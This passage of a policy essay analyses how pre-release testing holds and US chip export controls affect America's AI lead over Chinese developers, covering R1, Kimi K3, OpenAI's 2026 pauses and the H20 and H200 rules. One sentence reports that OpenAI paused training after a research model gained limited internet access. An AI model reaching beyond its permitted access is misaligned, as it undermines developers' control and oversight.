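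The index is convenient but not essential, because the shares depend only on the number of days. Progress has recently been faster than 14 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about six points above the trend. When progress speeds up, each day of waiting loses more points, but each month of lead also represents more points.

A 30-day hold would therefore use up a modest part of the lead, and a 90-day hold a large part. Opponents of the May draft had a reasonable objection to the length of its hold, even if "lose the race" overstated the effect.

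Actual release dates make the difference clearer, because the best available score jumps when a new model comes out. When K3 came out on 16 July 2026, it was 5.2 points below the best American model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Under a 30-day hold, Fable 5 would have come out on 9 July, a week before K3, so K3 would have trailed by the same 5.2 points. Under a 90-day hold, the best publicly available American model would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 1.2 points ahead of K3, well within the margin of error.

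A compulsory 30-day hold in late 2024 would have delayed OpenAI's release of o1 to 16 January 2025, four days before R1. A 90-day hold would have delayed it to 17 March, and R1 would have been the highest-scoring public model in the world for eight weeks. Biden's order imposed no such wait, but anyone proposing a long hold on every leading model should expect similar periods and the political reaction to them.

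However, R1 would have led only among publicly available models. OpenAI would still have had o1 and o3 internally. Winning customers depends on the release date, but for military or scientific purposes the more important lead is in what American developers and their government can already use, and a hold on public release need not reduce that lead.

OpenAI's handling of o3 shows the difference between delaying a release and falling behind in research. It announced the model with test results and then took 117 days to release it, longer than the 90 days that alarmed Sacks, though no law required it to wait. OpenAI used the time to keep developing the model, not just to test it, and few people would say its research fell 117 days behind.

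### When a delay would grow

When a hold only postpones releases, the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next. If a company finishes a new model every two months and waits 30 days before releasing each one, every model comes out 30 days late, including the second and third.

The delay does build up if each hold also slows work on the next model. Let *s* be the number of days of development lost to each hold. The *n*th model then comes out *d* + (*n* − 1) × *s* days late. OpenAI released seven numbered versions of GPT-5, from the original in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so an example with seven models covers about a year. With a 30-day hold, the seventh model is 30 days late if no development is lost, 90 days late if each hold loses ten days of development, and 210 days late if development stops entirely during each hold. A delay of 210 days is longer than a six-month lead.

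Failed tests could slow development because engineers who expected to be working on the next model would have to fix the old one and submit it again. Under pre-approval, there might be no limit on how long this took. Some of that time would be useful, since the purpose of testing is to find serious dangers before release, but a regulator with vague standards or too few staff could also cause long delays for no benefit. OpenAI releases a version about every eight weeks, so 90-day tests would overlap, and the regulator would usually have more than one of the company's models waiting.

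Lost revenue matters too, because developers buy computing power with income and investors' money. A company could keep selling its previous model during a hold, so it would lose only the extra income from the new one. A large developer could probably withstand a month's hold, but a start-up with no earlier product might not.

The most damaging rule would be a ban on using a new model inside the company until it had passed its tests. Developers increasingly rely on their latest models to write code and run experiments, so the ban would directly slow development of the next model. There are safety reasons for some checks at this stage, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI now requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff. But a rule on internal use would affect the US lead differently from a rule on release, so the figures for a 30-day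 hold do not apply to it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, which goes further than a release requirement would. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

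About six weeks after work resumed, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI found the two roughly level on its index. OpenAI evidently remained in the leading group after the pauses, which together had lasted less than a month.

This is encouraging for supporters of testing, but it is a single case, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have released without the pauses. OpenAI may already have done most of the work on Astra by August. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only about a week before Astra, so a month could have decided which company released first. The case is also better evidence about competition between American companies than about the lead over China. Anthropic and Google could carry on while OpenAI paused, whereas a legal requirement would apply to all three.

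### Foreign models that US rules cannot reach

Even a release requirement that barely reduced the US lead might achieve little if a foreign company published an equally dangerous model anyway. This objection became more pressing in August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at building working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

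Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety tests, but no American official could have made it do so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

Restrictions on American models can also hinder people with good intentions. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards kept leading American models from helping. The American companies chose those safeguards themselves, but a badly designed law could make the problem worse.

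Supporters of testing can reply that the most dangerous abilities have so far tended to appear in American models first. If officials learn in February what the best American model can do to a bank's software, and an open Chinese model can do the same in June, banks have four months to fix the flaws. On this view, the US lead is a reason to test, because it gives defenders time they would not have if China were ahead. The early access for trusted partners in the June 2026 order rests on similar reasoning.

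By the same reasoning, if Chinese developers are six months behind and publish their weights, keeping an American model off the market for a year protects the public from its abilities for six months at most. That protection might last a little longer if Chinese companies needed to learn from the American model. An indefinite ban would make sense only if other countries adopted one too, or if the American model was dangerous in a way that the Chinese ones were not.

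US law does have some power over foreign models. Congress could restrict which models American cloud companies host or government agencies buy, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Such rules could keep a model out of most American businesses, but they would do little to stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

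*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) offers a more radical reply. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security policy. The policy assumes that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that AI abilities spread within months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives them up permanently for a brief advantage. Its rivals then do the same, and every country ends up more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and, eventually, AI systems that nobody can control.

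As evidence that leads are brief, Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such percentages are popular but hard to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave the gap as 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) later described a gap of around 3% as "the lowest on record", although both earlier figures were lower. The nine and two percent came from ratings based on users' votes, where the zero point is arbitrary. K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding, 1,679 points to 1,631, is also about 3%, and on the usual scale it means that people preferred K3's work about 57% of the time. None of these figures can be converted into months. The estimates in months support Abiri's point that leads are short, but they also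 show that the gap has lasted for years, because American companies keep improving their models too.

Abiri's second claim, that good rules often help innovation, is harder to accept for AI. As Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and Tesla's success under emissions standards is little evidence of how long a biological weapons test would delay a language model's release. Clear rules may well help companies that currently fear unpredictable lawsuits, but that benefit would have to be weighed against the delay.

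The argument about rapid spread also creates a problem for Abiri's own position. If a Chinese company can release a free model that matches an American one within six months, American safeguards lose effectiveness as quickly as the American lead shrinks. Abiri wants countries to stop racing and govern the technology together, which would solve this problem if they agreed. Until they do, supporters of domestic testing have to justify it by what officials and defenders can accomplish in the months before a similar foreign model appears.

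## The same release as an argument about chip export controls

American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but they can restrict the chips it trains on, because American companies design the best ones. R1's release therefore also started a dispute over whether those restrictions had worked. Some people who cited R1 when they opposed rules on American developers also used it to argue for stricter chip export controls.

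### The rules up to January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one of their aims as strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. The controls covered the whole industry because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial AI companies closely to the armed forces, so the United States could not keep chips from the military alone.

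Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told the House science committee that the rule was based on a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS measures processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power, cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the H800.

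CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the 2022 rule. BIS underestimated how far a company could get by combining many weaker chips, and it relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The new rule used TPP and performance density (TPP divided by chip area). The change ended sales of the H800 after nearly seven months on the market. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory.

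| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Barred from its release |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, under licence since that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

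The Biden administration published one more rule, the AI diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with close allies exempt and about 150 countries in a middle tier. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a developer would also have needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if it had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had not published the weights. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

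### The case that the controls had failed

R1 appeared 27 months after the first controls. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan called this "contrary to what export controls promised". He concluded that the controls "cannot kill innovation", because companies that cannot buy the best chips find other methods. Atalan wanted narrower controls instead of blanket ones, and warned that countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier would either build their own industries or turn to China.

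Some people went further and argued that the shortage of chips had caused DeepSeek's advances. There is some evidence for this, since DeepSeek's techniques for keeping chips busy while data moved between them help more on a chip with slow links, and the H800 had slow links only because of the 2022 rule.

But most of what made V3 cheap, including its mixture-of-experts design and memory savings, would have been useful on any chip. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek had innovated, arguing that the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American ones. He may have overstated how close their resources were, but his point about motive is sound, because American developers look for the same savings even though they have far more chips.

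DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, quotes this remark and argues that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. Liang had reason to complain about the bans, but also to play them down in front of customers and recruits.

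R1 was a poor test of the export controls as they stood in January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, and the change did not remove chips already in Chinese data centres. At most, R1 showed that the 2022 rule had been badly designed.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, thought the controls had so far done little to reduce China's capacity. Critics could treat that as a failure, while supporters could argue that the controls needed more time. In early 2025, nobody had much evidence that the controls were working.

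### Amodei and Ball in favour of the controls

Amodei wrote that R1 made the export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that American companies would have that many chips. If China also got them, both countries would have such systems, and Amodei feared that China would direct more of its talent and money towards military uses. If China did not get them, he expected the United States and its allies to be ahead for a time, and thought they might stay ahead by using AI to build better AI.

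Amodei argued that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. The 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had would have cost about $1 billion, and a country can hide a purchase of that size. At the same price, a million chips would cost about $20 billion, which is much harder to hide, and the chips would be difficult to smuggle. He also took the reported mix of DeepSeek's chips as a sign that the controls were working. It included H800s bought before the ban and H20s that were still legal, and he thought that without controls the company would have had only H100s. He wrote that any H100s it owned must have been smuggled, though he noted that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant".

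He attributed R1's closeness to o1 to unusual timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to produce leading models at once. He expected the number of chips to matter again once developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

Ball defended the controls on different grounds. He thought they were always unlikely to stop a particular Chinese company from reaching a given test score, because algorithms are knowledge, and discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". But he argued that a country benefits economically and militarily from a model by running it for millions or billions of people, which takes far more chips than training it once. He thought the controls were better understood as an attempt to deny China a whole computing system.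 Atalan, though much more critical of the controls, agreed that a shortage of chips would probably stop China from offering its AI services to the whole world.

Ball's version is harder to refute by pointing to a new Chinese model, but that also makes it harder to test. If no model can count against the controls, their supporters need some other measure of success, such as how many people Chinese companies can serve or what they charge. OpenRouter's figures show the leading American developers losing much of their share of traffic, which is awkward for those supporters. But the figures do not measure how much computing power China has, because many of the competing models have open weights and American companies can run them on American chips.

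Ball also wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again as Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips reached data centres, and Amodei expected the gap in computing power to grow greatly. The gap between the models did not clearly widen over the following eighteen months. One possible reason is distillation, which Reuters noted in November 2026 could undercut the chip controls. Another is that Chinese companies kept getting American computing power by legal or disputed routes.

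### The H20 dispute

Amodei wanted to ban the H20 as well. In April 2025 IFP made a detailed case for a ban, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips for more than $16 billion. These orders would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s.

The H20 is a weak chip by the government's measure, with about 15% of the H100's TPP. But IFP found it 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, 19% more than the H100's 3.35, and this accounts for nearly all of the H20's advantage.

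This mattered more after R1, because reasoning models need a lot of inference to answer questions and reinforcement learning had made inference part of training as well. BIS had chosen its measures when inference mattered much less. Whether the order would have given China the "millions of chips" that worried Amodei depends on how the chips would be used. The 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s by TPP, but almost 1.6 million H100s by IFP's figure for inference speed.

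IFP argued that BIS could act under an existing rule, which banned exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. By IFP's calculation, a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer, so the three companies would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 sites to stay within the law. IFP thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster had probably broken the same rule, even though DeepSeek could lawfully buy the chips in it.

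The usual objection to a ban is that it helps Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, by giving it Nvidia's customers. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to serve them. Huawei's newest chip, the 910C, reportedly ran models at about 60% of the H100's speed. It depended on parts that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through shell companies, perhaps enough for a million chips. IFP also pointed out that Nvidia could already sell everything it made, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. These points answer the commercial objection for 2025, but not the longer-term worry that Huawei would improve if it were protected from Nvidia's competition.

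Soon after IFP published its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20, on the grounds that the chips might end up in supercomputers.

### The House committee's investigation

The House select committee on competition with China published its own investigation into DeepSeek in the same month and called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It found that the app sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to a Chinese state telecommunications company, that the chatbot censored political subjects, and that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. It also found that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were by then restricted.

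For the last finding, the committee took its chip numbers from SemiAnalysis, whose estimate was uncertain, and counted chips that had been legal when DeepSeek bought them. It had more direct grounds for suspecting smuggling, because Singapore had charged three people over server shipments and the Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips there.

Most of the committee's recommendations concerned chips. It wanted Congress and the administration to:

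- extend the controls to the H20 and similar chips, and work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking tools
- control remote access to data centres that use American chips
- give BIS more money, and reward people who report violations
- require technology that reveals a chip's location before licensing restricted chips for countries where smuggling is common
- stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models

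The committee asked for federal security standards to help American developers prevent distillation and theft, and wanted national security agencies to work with them on testing frontier models. It did not conclude from DeepSeek's success that Washington should leave developers alone, and its position was closer to Biden's order than that of Sacks, who drew on the same event.

### From the H20 to the H200

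The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Sacks defended the change by arguing that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese regulators then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip, which suggests that Beijing also wanted those customers for Huawei.

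In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share, and BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would now judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to stop banned companies from using the chips over the internet.

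The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing power. It has as much processing power as the H800s DeepSeek used to train R1, and its links to other chips are more than twice as fast. A year after R1's release, the government was therefore willing to license a better chip than DeepSeek had used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy helps China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

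### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another country and accessing them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. The rules did not fully cover this practice. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign branches had needed licences since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but that rule concerned companies that received chips, not those that rented access to them. The House had passed a bill in January to give the Commerce Department clearer power over remote access.

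On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of using restricted chips. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote in a post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence with the post, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he was right, Moonshot had the best American chips, so K3 is little evidence of whether a developer can do without them.

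In November the administration closed much of the gap. BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

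The threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million TPP, so a similar cluster rented from one data centre would now be almost three times the threshold. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3 on 760 rented chips, but the main run would take about five months instead of 55 days, and frontier models have since become far larger.

People at two Chinese companies thought the chip rule could delay their models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A person familiar with the work said the chip rule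 could delay the model until 2027.

These forecasts come from unnamed people, and a Chinese company might exaggerate the damage to discourage further limits or to excuse a late model. But they agree with what Liang had said about DeepSeek and concern specific plans. They are better evidence of what limits Chinese developers than R1 was, because R1 came from a company that already had the chips it needed.

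Suppose a developer releases a new model every *T* months, and each one comes out *L* months behind the American leaders. Because the leaders keep improving between releases, the developer is on average roughly *L* + *T*/2 months behind. With K3's gap of about five months, the average is eight months if releases are six months apart and eleven if they are twelve months apart. The extra three months are about what a compulsory 90-day hold would take off the US lead. In practice, Moonshot might fall further behind, because it would also have less computing power for each release. China as a whole might fall behind by less, since other companies would release models in between.

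Congress was preparing to go further in December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last agreement the plan needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that Scott had not backed the measures before. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 would remain available case by case. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

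### Opposing rules at home while supporting them for chips

One can consistently cite R1 as an argument against domestic AI rules and for chip export controls. A short lead over China gives the United States reason to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow China's. Ball took this position, opposing a patchwork of state laws and supporting limits on chips. Other combinations of views on the two policies are possible, and each depends on a further premise.

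| Who | Rules on American AI developers | Limits on chip sales to China | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Supports some | Wants them stricter | Chips largely decide the length of the lead, and democracies can spend part of it on safety |
| Ball | Opposes a patchwork of state laws | Supports them, with doubts about the diffusion rule | Chips limit how widely China can use AI, while state laws burden Americans |
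| Sacks | Opposes them | Defended the H20 sales | Keeping Chinese customers away from Huawei is worth the computing power they gain |
| Nvidia | Opposes separate state laws | Opposes them | Chinese companies will manage without American chips, and America will lose the market |

Amodei's combination is the least intuitive, because he accepted that the lead was valuable but still favoured duties that might use some of it up. He saw the two policies as supporting each other. If chip controls lengthen the lead from six months to nine, a 30-day test uses up 11% of it instead of 16%. But the plan only works if effective chip controls come first. Otherwise the tests use up part of a lead that is not growing. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so the controls do it little harm.

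Nvidia has the opposite commercial motive, because both export controls and separate state laws would reduce its sales. Jensen Huang has called the controls a failure and warned that the state laws would bring the AI industry to a halt. He may be right about Huawei, but if Moonshot really does need twice as long without American chips, Chinese companies still rely on them.

People are inconsistent when they apply different standards of evidence to different rules. If DeepSeek's success shows that the chip controls failed, it also shows that China's rules on public chatbots did no harm, since DeepSeek succeeded under both. A person who believes that regulation holds companies back cannot accept this. Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek would have done better with more chips. That is reasonable, but opponents of regulation can likewise say that American companies would have done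 better without Biden's order, and supporters of regulation can't dismiss the point merely because those companies were ahead. Both sides therefore need evidence of how much a particular rule slowed a particular company.

The idea that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive raises a similar difficulty. If a shortage of chips leads engineers to find better methods, legal duties at home might do the same. One can answer that a shortage rewards efficiency directly, whereas engineers learn nothing about training models from paperwork. That is a good answer for most rules, but a compute threshold does give developers some reason to use less compute.

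Chip controls also regulate American companies. To sell an H200 in China, Nvidia has to pay for outside testing, certify several facts about its customers and wait for an official to agree. This is the same kind of pre-approval that Sacks attacked as "an FDA for AI" when others proposed it for models. A supporter of chip licences can say that they burden China more than the United States, whereas a licence for models would burden only Americans. But someone who makes that defence can no longer claim that companies should never need the government's permission to sell a new technology.
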